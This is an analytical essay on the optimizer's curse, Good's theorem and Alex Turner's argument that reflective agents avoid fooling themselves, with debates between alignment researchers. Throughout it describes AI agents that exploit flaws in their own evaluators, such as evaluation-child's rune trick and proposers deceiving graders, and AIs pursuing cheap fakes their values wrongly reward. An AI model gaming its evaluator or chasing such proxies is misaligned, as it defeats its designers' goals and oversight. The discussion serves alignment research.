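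Suppose you draw 10,000 images from a generator that has learned to produce faces from photographs, and you keep the five that the classifier scores highest. The participant bet, without running the experiment, that all five would still be faces. The reasoning is sound if the generator hardly ever produces the meaningless patterns, because the classifier's errors are then mostly about which of two faces is more face-like, and those errors do little harm.

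The participant on the other side replied by measuring search in bits. One bit of search narrows the candidates to the better half, two bits to the best quarter, and so on. Taking the best of 10,000 images is about 13 bits of search, because 2¹³ is roughly 8,000, and keeping the best five is about 11. If it takes n bits of search to make the generator produce a fooling image, anyone who stays a little below n bits gets the benefits of searching without much danger. The participant left open how large n is, and allowed that it might be large enough for the method to be safe in practice.

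For example, if one image in a million is a fooling image, then n is about 20. A search through 10,000 images from this generator has a 1 percent chance of including one, while a search through 10 million, which is about 23 bits, almost certainly includes several. The number of candidates alone is a poor measure of the danger, because 10,000 draws from the source of plans in the table would almost certainly include a fooling input.

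Bits of search can also add up faster than the number of candidates suggests. Suppose someone picks the best of 10,000 images, makes 10,000 variations on it, picks the best of those, and continues for ten rounds. Picking the best from a single batch of 100,000 images would be less than 17 bits of search. But if each round selects as strongly as the first, the ten rounds total about 133 bits, and the final image may be one that the original generator would practically never have produced.

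The reply also considered training the generator to produce images that the classifier scores highly. If the classifier has serious errors, the generator would learn to exploit them and would produce fooling images so often that even a small search would find one. An agent that has learned to think of whatever scores well resembles this second generator, while an agent whose ideas come from plans that really worked resembles the first.

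### Why free information should never hurt

These examples seem to conflict with a theorem of decision theory. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

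The proof compares two ways of combining the same numbers. Let eₖ be the possible results of an experiment, P(eₖ) their probabilities, and U(a | eₖ) the expected utility of action a given result eₖ. An agent that acts at once gets

max over a of [Σ P(eₖ) U(a | eₖ)],

because it has to choose one action for all the results. An agent that looks first gets

Σ P(eₖ) [max over a of U(a | eₖ)],

because it can choose a different action for each result. The second figure can't be lower than the first, since the informed agent always has the option of ignoring the result and doing what it would have done anyway. In the original example of A and B, the two figures were 10 and 11.6, before subtracting the cost of thinking.

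Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the experiment does not change the thing it is about. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will draw the right conclusion from the result and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who understands the result perfectly and then picks the worst action available.

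Even an agent that meets these conditions can't justify an endless series of free experiments by applying the theorem to each one. If more free information is always available, an agent that always collects it never acts. Skyrms concludes that we have to judge a way of deliberating as a whole.

The theorem also depends on a particular theory of rational choice. It fails in evidential decision theory, where an action's value depends partly on what the action indicates about the world. Skyrms's example is a variation on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box and leave a visible thousand behind. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. But if someone offers you a look inside first, you should refuse, because after looking you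 would take the thousand as well, and that would be a sign that the closed box is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

### From experiments to thinking

Someone who sits down to think about a problem usually can't list the thoughts they might have, the way they could list the possible results of an experiment. Skyrms extended Good's theorem to such cases, including ones where the agent just thinks about a subject and hopes for an insight. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) calls these cases "black-box learning". The agent doesn't need a description of what happens inside the box, as long as it can say what its estimates might be afterwards and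 regards the change as genuine learning.

Skyrms states "genuine learning" as an exact condition. For every estimate x that the agent might reach by thinking, if it supposes that its later estimate will be x, it must now expect the true value to be x. This is called the strict trust condition below. It is stronger than the ordinary trust condition, which requires only that the agent's present estimate equal the average of the estimates it expects to have later.

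The ordinary condition already rules out some ways of thinking, such as deliberation designed to produce good news, as Skyrms notes. For example, a novelist who plans to spend the evening rereading only the favourable reviews can expect to think better of the book by bedtime. If those reviews are a good reason to think better of it, the novelist can do so now; otherwise, the novelist shouldn't rely on the later opinion.

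In the optimizer's curse, raw scores fail the strict condition. The hotel with two reviews scored 11, but hotels with that score and so few reviews are worth 6.2 on average. If the traveller corrects the scores properly, hotels with a corrected score of 6.2 are worth 6.2 on average, and the strict condition holds. Good's theorem then applies, and looking at more hotels can't make the choice worse on average. So the theorem and the curse are compatible. If considering more options takes no time or other resources, it does harm only when the agent acts on scores that fail the strict condition because they are uncorrected or wrongly corrected.

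### Expecting to be misled

Philosophers have a stock example of an agent that expects its later beliefs to be wrong. Suppose a drug makes everyone who takes it almost certain that they can fly. Before taking it, you think there is practically no chance that you can fly, and you know that an hour afterwards you will think the chance is 99 percent. Your present estimate is far from the average of the estimates you expect to have later, so even the ordinary trust condition fails. You could restore it by becoming 99 percent certain now, but that would be absurd. The sensible response is to refuse the drug, or at least to make sure beforehand that you can't try to fly.

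Ulysses has the same problem with the Sirens, whose song makes sailors stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. He has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the song without being able to act on what it makes him believe.

Critics of the trust condition use such cases as counterexamples, since Ulysses seems rational yet violates it. Huttegger replies that the condition works as a diagnosis. An agent whose present and expected later beliefs violate it doesn't regard the coming change as rational learning, and Ulysses is right not to regard the Sirens' effect on him that way. The diagnosis doesn't settle what to do about the change. Someone who expects to forget a phone number also violates the condition, but writing it down may not be worth the effort.

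In a later chapter, *Reflection* (2017), Huttegger argues for the converse of Skyrms's claim, that if learning is never expected to make any decision worse, the trust condition holds. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) extends this argument to a more general mathematical setting. An agent that violates the condition can therefore expect the change in its beliefs to make some possible decision worse, though it may never face that decision.

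### A and B again

A small change to the example of A and B shows how this affects an agent deciding whether to think. As before, A is worth 10 and B has a score of 8. Thinking about B reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5 and moves B's score to 14 with probability 0.4 or to 4 with probability 0.6. But this time, B is worth only 9 when its score comes out at 14, because some of the arguments that raise the score are misleading. Suppose also that B is worth 7⅓ when its score comes out at 4, so that its present score of 8 is still accurate on average.

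Checking the averages would not reveal the problem. The later scores still average 8, so the ordinary trust condition holds. The true worths average 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 7⅓ = 8, so the present score is also accurate. Only the strict condition fails, because a later score of 14 goes with a true worth of 9. The standard formula still gives an estimate of 1.1 in favour of thinking.

Suppose first that the agent knows about the misleading arguments and will still allow for them after thinking. It will treat a 14 as a 9 and keep A, and it will also keep A if the score drops to 4. Nothing it could find would change its choice, so thinking leaves it worse off by 0.5, the penalty for thinking.

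Now suppose that the agent will be taken in. If the score comes out at 14, it switches to B and gets 9 where it could have had 10. On average it ends up with

0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 9.1,

which is 0.9 less than it would have had by taking A at once. Of this loss, 0.5 is the cost of the thinking and 0.4 comes from choosing worse.

The effect of an inflated score depends on how inflated it is. If w is B's true worth when its score is 14, and B is never worth more than 10 when its score is 4, the net value of thinking is as follows.

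| True worth w behind a score of 14 | Agent that will discount the score | Agent that will be taken in |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2.9 |

When B's worth, w, is at least 10, the two kinds of agent do equally well, because switching to B is not a mistake even though B is worth less than they expected. Thinking leaves them better off overall when w is above 11.25. When w is below 10, the agent that discounts can never lose more than the value it gives up to think, while the losses of the agent that is fooled keep growing as w falls.

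If thinking used no resources, the first agent would have no reason to decline it, but the second still would whenever w is below 10. It is therefore rational to decline thinking in two situations. In the first, the resources it would use are worth more than the expected improvement in the choice. In the second, the agent expects that it would afterwards act on a score it already has reason to distrust, and that this would do more harm than the rest of the thinking would do good. Only in the second situation would it make sense to give something up to avoid a line of thought.

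An agent can therefore benefit from thinking without meeting the strict trust condition. *Local Trust*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point about relying on other people. Suppose that when a forecaster, Alice, says there is a 75 percent chance of rain, the right estimate is 70 percent. She is a little overconfident, but letting her decide about the umbrella can still be better than deciding without her, whatever the payoffs are, because her other forecasts make up for this error. *Local Trust* adds that it is better still to hear her forecast and then use 70 percent. The discounting agent corrects its own score in the same way. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) build a general theory of deference on this weaker kind of trust, in which trusting someone's opinions means preferring to base decisions on them.

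This is consistent with Huttegger's result because his argument covers a wider range of decisions. Alice may be a good guide to every ordinary bet on rain and still be a bad guide to a bet that is offered only on days when she says 75 percent. If that bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72 percent, anyone who follows her will accept it and lose money on average. An agent that chooses its own thoughts could have a similar problem if its options depend on its conclusions, for example if a salesman makes his offer only after the buyer has been persuaded.

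The calculation for A and B assumed that the agent knows, before thinking, what a 14 will actually be worth. An agent without this knowledge calculates that thinking is worth 1.1, goes ahead with it, and loses 0.9 on average if it takes the score at face value. To decline to think for the right reason, the agent must know something beforehand that it will fail to use afterwards. This is easy to imagine with drugs and Siren songs, which overpower what the victim used to know. With ordinary thinking, an agent that can foresee the mistake can often remember the warning too, and then it loses at most the time spent thinking.

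## The argument that a reflective agent avoids fooling itself

In three essays from 2022, the first co-written with Garrett Baker, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that agents able to think about their own thinking will usually have this kind of foresight and act on it. The essays began as a criticism of AI designs in which one component proposes plans and another grades them. Turner expected the proposer to use its intelligence to deceive the grader. An agent that simply cared about something in the world would have no reason to deceive itself.

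### The two children

Turner and Baker imagine a mother who can change what her son cares about, and whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, or simply about working hard and behaving well. In the essays, the boy is "evaluation-child" in the first case and "value-child" in the second.

At first the two children behave alike. Evaluation-child plans each day by scoring plans with a mental model of his mother, and plans with a lot of studying score well. As he grows cleverer, he notices flaws in her judgement. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the teacher score slightly higher than they should. Eventually he discovers that if he draws a certain string of runes on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million instead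 of the usual eight or nine. From then on he has no reason to study. Value-child makes mistakes too, but a plan to draw runes involves no hard work, so it doesn't appeal to him.

Evaluation-child exploits the model of his mother in his own head, so his real mother never has to see the blackboard. This means he is fooling an evaluator rather than tampering with one.

Evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer, an agent that aims for a high score from an evaluator, regardless of what the score was meant to measure. Value-child is a values-executor, an agent that aims at something in the world and uses evaluations only as a means to it. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation to have a fun day. They would be a grader-optimizer only if their whole goal in life were to find the plan they would rate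 as most fun.

Turner's second essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, ends with a quiz about two men named Bill. One finds the windows of his workshop shattered and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, gives himself a few more seconds to think of other ideas, and decides not to spend time on theories about where the diamonds went. The other lies on his bed and wants only to believe that he has real diamonds. He has been studying psychology and neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. According to Turner, only the Bill on the bed is a grader-optimizer. The robbed Bill also chooses his thoughts carefully, but based on how likely they are to get the diamonds back.

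Turner considers several ways to rescue the design with a proposer and a grader, and rejects them all. Making the grader cleverer as the proposer gets cleverer doesn't help much if the proposer can tailor its plans to how the grader works. Accepting any plan above a high threshold, instead of only the best one, still lets through plans that scored well because of an error. Giving suspicious plans the lowest possible mark works only if the grader can recognise all of them, which was the original difficulty. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against a proposer of equal intelligence.

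This argument rests on what Turner cites as the "non-adversarial principle", that designers should not run a search that will harm them if it succeeds. Even if the search fails, it wastes computing power. Building a system that has to be protected from its own search is like adding a small refrigerator to a toaster to cool the toast down. An agent can break the same rule by searching through every possible plan, including those that would trick it, because it then has to defend its judgement against its own search.

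### Four premises

Turner then applies the idea to an AI that wants to make diamonds and can either improve its methods of synthesis or search through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences. The AI predicts that the second kind of search would trick it and produce few diamonds, so it works on synthesis. This reasoning rests on four premises:

1. The agent's thoughts are among its choices, and its values steer them.
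2. It can predict which ways of thinking would fool it.
3. Its present values count falling for a trick as a loss.
4. No part of it seeks a high score for its own sake.

If all four are true, the agent will reject a line of thought that it expects to fool it, unless that line of thought offers enough benefit to outweigh the harm. This holds whatever the agent values. Turner expects that an AI that cared only about paperclips would protect its judgement about paperclips in the same way, and would kill everyone if it became powerful enough. So the argument covers what the agent itself would count as errors, and Turner does not offer it as a reason to think that any reflective agent is safe.

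### Can the agent choose how it searches?

The premise that thoughts are choices fits everyday experience. For example, a writer decides whether to spend another five minutes on a paragraph by predicting whether the extra time will improve it. Turner thinks values guide this decision just as they guide a decision to cross the room.

The second essay illustrates this with value-child's first morning at school. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about games during maths class and learn less. So he asks a boy about a homework problem and starts walking away. He can't stop himself from daydreaming at will, but he can avoid the conversation that would set it off. This indirect control is enough for the argument, as long as the agent can use it before the harmful thinking starts.

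Some planners, such as an agent that runs an exhaustive search, have no such control. The agent predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan, but, as one reader of the essays pointed out, it never considers what would happen if it came up with plans in a different way. If it did, it could work out that scoring every plan is likely to turn up one that fools the evaluator, and it could drop the method. In the earlier example with one fooling input per thousand plans, an agent that knew the odds and could choose its method would stop after a hundred or so plans, which an exhaustive search can't do.

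It is harder than it looks to write down a planner that does. Turner's third essay includes a short program for a diamond-seeking agent. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the consequences, and has the agent's diamond value score them. It then draws five possible changes from a component that has learned to suggest changes to plans. If a change leads to a higher score, the program adopts it. Finally, it carries out the plan, and if there is more to do, it goes through the whole cycle again. (As printed, the program predicts the consequences of the old plan where it should use the changed one, so no change would ever count as an improvement. This is presumably a slip.)

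The program never evaluates its own search method. It always draws five changes from the same source, without checking whether five are too many or whether the source tends to produce plans that fool it. According to a comment in the code, a plan may itself contain a search, such as research into better synthesis. In that case the program would predict where the search leads before starting it. But the outer loop, which determines which searches the agent considers, stays fixed. Turner describes the program as a quick attempt that leaves a lot out, and concedes that no satisfying version exists yet.

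Turner also cites people as existing examples of effective reflective agents. Their example makes it plausible that an agent can steer its own thinking to some extent, but it doesn't show how much of an AI's search would be under the AI's control. A search that runs automatically could find inputs that fool the agent before the agent could object.

### Seeing a trick without falling for it

To avoid a trick, the agent has to recognise it before engaging with it. A pensioner who gets a letter from a known swindler can throw it away unread, because she can tell from the sender that it might persuade her to do something stupid. Similarly, an AI can decide not to simulate a hostile superintelligence without working through any of the superintelligence's arguments. Turner's main examples involve another mind that is trying to manipulate the agent, and these are the easiest tricks to spot in advance.

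Other mistakes come without warning. Tailcalled, a pseudonymous commenter, suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that he gets distracted because nobody has operated on his brain, and ask a friend to do the surgery, which would kill him. Turner agreed that a mistake this bad could happen, but replied that value-child isn't looking for ways to be wrong. This is a weaker conclusion than the premises were supposed to support. An agent that doesn't seek out inputs that would fool it may still encounter them, and its values help it avoid only the ones it foresees.

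An agent's own thinking can create the danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Emmy, an imaginary agent who is part of the world she reasons about. If she solves a problem by setting up intelligent subsystems in her own mind, she has to keep them weak, contain them, or make sure they share her goals. Otherwise they may deceive her to further their own goals. To predict this, she would need to know what subsystems a line of reasoning will set up before she begins it.

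An agent also makes predictions with the same faculties that the trick exploits. Suppose an investor overrates his ability to see through a sales pitch. When he considers whether it would be safe to attend the presentation, he relies on the same inflated opinion and decides that it would. An agent whose evaluator overrates a certain kind of plan may likewise overrate the research that leads to such plans. The agent will catch the error by reflecting only if it has a separate source of knowledge about it, such as a record of past disappointments or general knowledge of how minds like its own go wrong.

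Prediction also takes effort that small errors don't justify. Turner gives the example of someone choosing between three research directions who happens to be grumpy while considering the second. The mood may lead that person to miss the best option, but that is hardly a disaster. Turner thinks the optimizer's curse comes in degrees, and a reflective agent needs to avoid only its extreme forms.

Whether a reflective agent can avoid fooling itself depends on how many lines of thought it considers and how many of them would fool it disastrously. Suppose that one in a thousand would, and that the agent recognises nine out of ten of these in advance. If it considers 100 lines of thought, the chance that a disastrous one gets past it is about 1 percent. If it considers 10,000, the chance is 63 percent. It would have to recognise 999 out of every 1,000 disastrous ones to bring the chance back down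 to 1 percent. The ones it misses are also the kind it is worst at recognising, so more practice on obvious cases may not help.

Wei Dai, another commenter, pressed this point, arguing that people choose their thoughts reflectively yet still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Dai added that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to do as much searching as that society, and could hit on dangerous thoughts just as often. Turner replied that most of these cases involve other people trying to manipulate the victim. Dai answered that many strange ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than the essays had assumed.

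Turner raises a related worry in an imaginary dialogue with Nate Soares, a well-known pessimist about AI alignment. The worry is that an AI that keeps getting smarter implicitly considers more options, which brings the curse back. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that deludes it, because that would lead to fewer diamonds. This is right if the AI can predict the delusion. Turner includes that condition, but the imaginary Soares has reason to doubt that it holds.

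### Judging the future by present values

Suppose the agent does foresee that a line of thought will fool it. Whether it then stays away depends on how it values the result. Let M be a method of searching for plans, p the plan that the agent would choose after using M, and c(M) the cost of the search. The agent could value the method by the score that it expects to give the plan afterwards:

value of M = average of [score of p after using M] − c(M).

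Or it could value the method by what it now expects the plan to achieve:

value of M = average of [present value of the outcome of p] − c(M).

Suppose that research on synthesis would lead the diamond-maker to a plan that it scores at 100 and that actually yields 90 diamonds. Simulating a hostile mind would lead it to a plan that it scores at a million and that yields none. If the two searches take equal effort, the first formula ranks the simulation higher and the second ranks the research higher. An agent using either formula may know all four numbers.

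The standard estimate of a computation's value is of the first type, since it averages the scores the agent will have after thinking. The two formulas agree if the agent's later scores meet the strict trust condition, but they differ exactly when the agent expects to be misled. An agent that applied the usual formula mechanically would then spend computation on a line of thought that it had correctly predicted would trick it. So Turner's conclusion doesn't follow from reflection alone, because the agent also has to value its future thinking by its present standards.

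Everitt and colleagues analysed the same device as a way to prevent tampering. Turner gives the example of a man who is kind except when he and his wife stay at a certain holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards her. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will avoid the house and try to rid himself of the anger. If he is already there, the anger is among his present values, and the argument gives no reason to expect him to leave.

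Judging by present values protects an agent from a trick that it foresees, but not from one that it is already examining. If the pensioner opens the swindler's letter, the letter works on the values she has now. A fooling plan can do the same to an agent that scores it in full detail. The agent therefore has to decide from a rough description whether to think the plan through.

This premise doesn't distinguish between the two children either. In an appendix to the second essay, Turner discusses a design by Daniel Dewey in which an agent uses its reward calculator to judge possible futures, instead of predicting what the calculator will display. Turner points out that evaluation-child already does this. The child applies his present model of his mother to each plan he thinks of, and still goes for the runes.

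### Wanting the score itself

Evaluation-child satisfies the other premises well enough. He chooses his thoughts, he can predict which plans will trick the model, and he judges those plans by his present values. But he values a high score from the model, so he counts tricking it as a gain. The argument therefore needs the premise that no part of the agent seeks a high score for its own sake.

The essays sometimes go further and suggest that grader-optimizers work against their own interests, so any reflective agent would stop being one. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed this in an exchange with cfoster0, a forum user who defended the essays. In a comment included in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, Shah divides the question into two cases, depending on whether the agent thinks about its own evaluations.

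Shah's example of an agent without such metacognition is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. As *Embedded Agency* describes it, AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from the environment. It chooses each action, based on everything that has happened so far, to maximize its expected reward. Because the reward comes from outside the agent, Shah counts AIXI as a grader-optimizer, and sees no sense in which it would do better by its own standards if it stopped being one. AIXI can't regard a high reward as a mistake because it has no other standard to compare the reward with. Cfoster0 accepted the point and replied, "I claimed too much there."

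In the other case, the agent does think about whether its evaluations could be mistaken. Shah argued that both kinds of agent would then guard against errors. The Bill who wants only to believe that he has diamonds might worry that if he put electrodes in his brain, the person who felt the satisfaction would no longer be him, so he would first study neuroscience and consciousness to make sure the plan didn't backfire. Shah saw this as the same kind of caution a diamond-seeking AI would show when deciding how many impurities a diamond may contain.

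Cfoster0 replied by dividing a grader into two parts, one that predicts a plan's outcome and one that scores the outcome. An agent that wants a high score for the real outcome has good reason to keep the prediction accurate, but it isn't a grader-optimizer as the essays define the term. A grader-optimizer wants a high score for the plan, so it will use its metacognition to find and exploit mistakes in the prediction. This seems right, and it explains how both sides could be partly correct. Bill, for example, protects his ability to believe but doesn't mind that the belief is false.

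So grader-optimizers can be perfectly coherent, and an agent will not stop being one just because it reflects. The premise is an assumption about what the agent wants. It could also be true of most of an agent but false of one part. In Turner's account, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, called "shards". A shard that favours luxury goods might lead the person to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase will stimulate the economy, so that the altruistic shard does not oppose it. People usually call this motivated reasoning. Turner expects it to disappear in agents smart enough to settle such conflicts by internal bargaining, but does not explain in detail how they would do so.

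Shah also doubted that the distinction shows up in how an agent works. Turner's program samples changes to a plan and keeps those that the diamond value scores more highly. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for high scores and asked what would have to change to make it a grader-optimizer. Turner first suggested replacing the diamond value with a value for high output from the diamond value, then added that the component that suggests changes would also differ. In an agent that wants diamonds, this component has been shaped by experience of getting diamonds, so it would rarely suggest an attack on the agent's own judgement, whereas in a grader-optimizer it would have learned to suggest such attacks.

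If, as this answer suggests, the agent rarely thinks of inputs that would fool it, then much of its protection depends on where its ideas come from rather than on reflection, as with the image generator trained on real faces. That may be good protection, but it weakens if the agent later learns from its own scores.

### Does saving effort remove the fooling plans?

Dai also objected that an AI that gives up exhaustive search would lose to a rival that comes as close to exhaustive search as possible. Turner thought this was backwards, because exhaustive search wastes computation both on plans that nobody needs to consider and on defending the evaluator against the worst of them. On this view, a sensible agent rules out large parts of the space of plans, as Turner does by typically considering three at most.

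An agent that drops plans just to save effort will drop only some of the plans that would fool it. It would avoid simulating a superintelligence, for example, because that would take an enormous amount of computation. But such an agent drops a plan when examining it takes more effort than the likely improvement to its choice is worth. To be safe, it would have to drop the plans it would misjudge, and those may be different plans. A get-rich-quick scheme takes a minute to consider and seems to promise a great deal, so the agent would look at it early. It might also skip a thorough check of its own judgement, because that takes a long time and usually changes nothing.

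Much depends on how the agent prunes its plans. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are a million possible plans, of which 1,000 are fooling inputs, and the agent keeps 10,000 plans for closer study.

| How the agent picks the 10,000 | Fooling inputs that remain | Share of the plans it studies |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| By a quick estimate that makes the same errors as its evaluator | up to 1,000 | up to 1 in 10 |
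| By a test that recognises every fooling input | 0 | none |

Pruning saves the agent the same amount of closer study in all three cases. In the second case, it also raises the share of studied plans that fool the agent, because the quick estimate has the same errors as the closer study and ranks those plans near the top.

Shah made the same objection without the numbers, arguing that choosing between two or three plans is not safe in itself, because someone still has to explain how those plans came up. If they closely resemble plans that people or AI systems have already tried, the earlier results help show whether they are any good. Shah thought this could improve safety for a while, but that people would eventually want an AI to come up with something new. Turner replied that an agent would want to explore regions that it expects to be free of fooling inputs. That motive is reasonable,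 but it is separate from economy, and it again assumes that the agent can predict which regions those are.

### Robust grading and instilled values

Shah's main disagreement with the essays was about how to build an AI. A capable AI selects very strongly among plans, so a small flaw in the standard it uses can lead to terrible results. The danger is that a grader-optimizer will trick its grader, or that a values-executor will have different values from the ones its designers meant to give it. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah asked how the mother would make sure that she got value-child instead.

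Cfoster0 answered that the essays are about how an agent should think, not how to produce an agent that thinks that way. Producing the agent is a problem for both designs, but the designers of a grader-optimizer also have to find a grader that the agent can't exploit, and then get the agent to aim at that grader's scores. The designers of a values-executor only have to get it to aim at diamonds. A values-executor that aims at diamonds will use its own intelligence to improve its judgement and avoid being tricked, and its idea of a diamond doesn't have to withstand every possible attack.

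Shah accepted that one problem is better than two, all else being equal, but thought these two were really the same. To give an AI the right values, its trainers have to reward the right behaviour. If they misjudge its plans during training, for instance by mistaking pictures of diamonds for diamonds, they will sometimes reward the wrong thoughts. So they can instil the right values only if they can evaluate the AI's plans accurately, and if they can do that, they already have a robust grader.

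As Shah pointed out, the last step is the weak one. An evaluation method that is 80 percent reliable might be good enough for training, while a grader that a clever proposer is constantly trying to fool might need to be more than 99 percent reliable. There is some reason to expect this gap, because early in training the AI can't yet search for the trainers' mistakes very effectively, whereas a capable grader-optimizer looks for the grader's mistakes all the time. But even occasional mistakes in training could leave an AI with the wrong values, which it would pursue as capably as the right ones.

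Cfoster0 thought the deeper problem was understanding why an AI makes its decisions. With good enough tools, trainers could reinforce thoughts that aim at diamonds without judging complicated plans. They could also use the tools to catch a grader-optimizer exploiting its grader. In that case, though, safety would depend on an outside restraint that the agent does not want to preserve.

In a separate thread, Turner tried to sum up the disagreement with Shah by guessing how hard each of them thought the steps would be.

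| Step | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Get an agent to aim at a grader's scores | very, very hard | hard |
| Get an agent to aim at a chosen thing in the world | moderate to hard | hard |
| Get good results once an agent aims at the scores | extremely hard | very hard |
| Get good results once an agent aims at the chosen thing | hard | hard |

Shah and cfoster0 ended their exchange closer to agreement. Cfoster0 still found values-executors more promising but granted that this wasn't obvious. Shah would have picked grader-optimizers if forced to choose, because people don't yet know exactly what they want an AI to value. A grader can give its highest mark to a plan that helps people work this out, whereas the designers of a values-executor have to decide in advance which values to instil.

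They did agree that a values-executor that reflects on its own thinking tries not to exploit errors in its values. This applies to almost-value-child as much as to value-child. If he foresaw that a line of thought would trick him into taking an easy course, he would avoid that line of thought and keep failing hard courses.

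## Cheap things the agent's values wrongly count as good

Almost-value-child fails his courses because his mother gave him slightly wrong values, and reflection only helps him pursue them. The three-option diamond case presents this difficulty as a choice between lines of research. A forum user proposed the case as an objection to Turner's essays, and called the easily made fakes that the AI also values "Liemonds".

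The AI avoids the hostile simulation but then researches fake diamonds instead of real ones, and both choices are right by its own values. The objector considers avoiding the simulation only "a minor victory".

The objector describes the fakes in two ways that don't quite match. The first is that somebody has designed them to pass for real, which sounds like a trick the AI would want to see through. The second is that the AI values them in full, in which case there is no trick to see through. Only the second description fits the rest of the case, and some of the disagreement about the case comes from relying on the first.

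### The choice in numbers

Suppose the AI has a budget of 1,000 and can make diamonds for 10 each, so it would make 100 if it stopped thinking now. It has time for one piece of research before it spends the budget. The example and its numbers are invented.

Research on diamonds has a 0.5 chance of halving the cost, which would let the AI make 200. Its expected gain is

0.5 × (200 − 100) = 50.

Research on fakes has only a 0.1 chance of working, but if it works, the AI can make fakes for 0.1 each. It would then spend the whole budget on 10,000 fakes. Since it values each fake as much as a diamond, the expected gain is

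0.1 × (10,000 − 100) = 990.

Suppose that if the AI runs the simulation, there is an even chance that the other mind talks it into a plan that produces nothing, and that otherwise the AI learns nothing useful. By the AI's present values, the expected change is 0.5 × (0 − 100) = −50, so it would rather do no research. It would choose research on fakes by a wide margin, and would still choose it if the chance of success were 1 in 100, because the expected gain would then be 99.

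The designers count only real diamonds. If the AI researches diamonds, it makes 150 on average. If it researches fakes, it makes 100 diamonds with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, which averages 90. So the research that the AI values at 990 is worth −10 to its designers. The damage grows if the AI can try again after each failure with the same chance of success, because the same calculation will lead it to research fakes every time. After 22 attempts, there is about a 90 percent chance that it has found the method.

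Reflection would not alert the AI to this error. The strict trust condition fails when the AI considers the simulation, because it expects to end up giving a high score to a plan that it now regards as worthless. But when it considers research on fakes, it expects to end up with 10,000 things that it values, and by its own standards it is right. The condition therefore holds, and the AI could compare its past estimates with the results for years without finding a discrepancy.

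### How sure must the agent be?

The AI might not be certain that fakes count. Let q be its credence that they do, meaning the probability it assigns to this. If research on fakes works, the AI can make 10,000 of them, with an expected value of 10,000q, or ignore the discovery and make 100 diamonds. As long as q is above 0.01 it makes the fakes, so the research has an expected gain of

0.1 × (10,000q − 100) = 1,000q − 10.

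This is more than 50 whenever q is above 0.06, so an AI that is 90 percent sure that fakes are worthless would still research them, for an expected gain of 90.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI that has no doubts but values each fake at only a fraction q of a diamond. An evaluator that rates a fake 90 percent lower than a diamond can still send the AI's research in the wrong direction.

More generally, let f be the cost of a fake, d the cost of a diamond, p the chance that research on fakes works, and r the chance that research on diamonds halves their cost. Research on fakes wins when

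q > (f/d) × (1 + r/p).

With the numbers above, this is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. The table shows what happens at other prices.

| Cost of a fake | Fakes the budget would buy | Expected gain if fakes count in full | Credence above which fakes win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10 | never |
| 2 | 500 | 40 | never |
| 1 | 1,000 | 90 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 990 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 9,990 | 0.006 |

Fakes that cost half or a fifth as much as a diamond don't tempt even an AI that values them in full, because research on diamonds is so much more likely to succeed. Below a fifth, each tenfold drop in the price of a fake cuts the credence needed for fakes to tempt the AI to a tenth.

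The calculation also assumes that twice as many stones are twice as good. If the AI had an order for 200 stones and no use for more, research on fakes would be worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the AI would research diamonds instead. If the value of a collection grew with the logarithm of its size, research on fakes that count in full would still be worth more, but only by 0.46 to 0.35. The case is therefore most convincing for an agent that always wants more.

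### Why the agent might never ask about fakes

A forum user who defended Turner's view thought that the AI would have no reason to consider researching fakes. The argument starts with how the AI got its values. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner tells a story in which trainers take a model that already knows a lot about the world and reward it for collecting diamonds. The story is meant to show that fairly simple methods could produce an AI that makes diamonds instead of pursuing some odd proxy. It counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because the story deliberately ignores everything else that people care about.

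In the defender's account, the AI repeatedly sees shiny objects during training, forms a concept of them, and gets rewarded for obtaining them. The rewards strengthen whatever thoughts led to them, such as looking for clear, hard stones or remembering where the last one was. They never strengthen the thought of looking for a loophole in the concept of a diamond, because that thought never led to a diamond.

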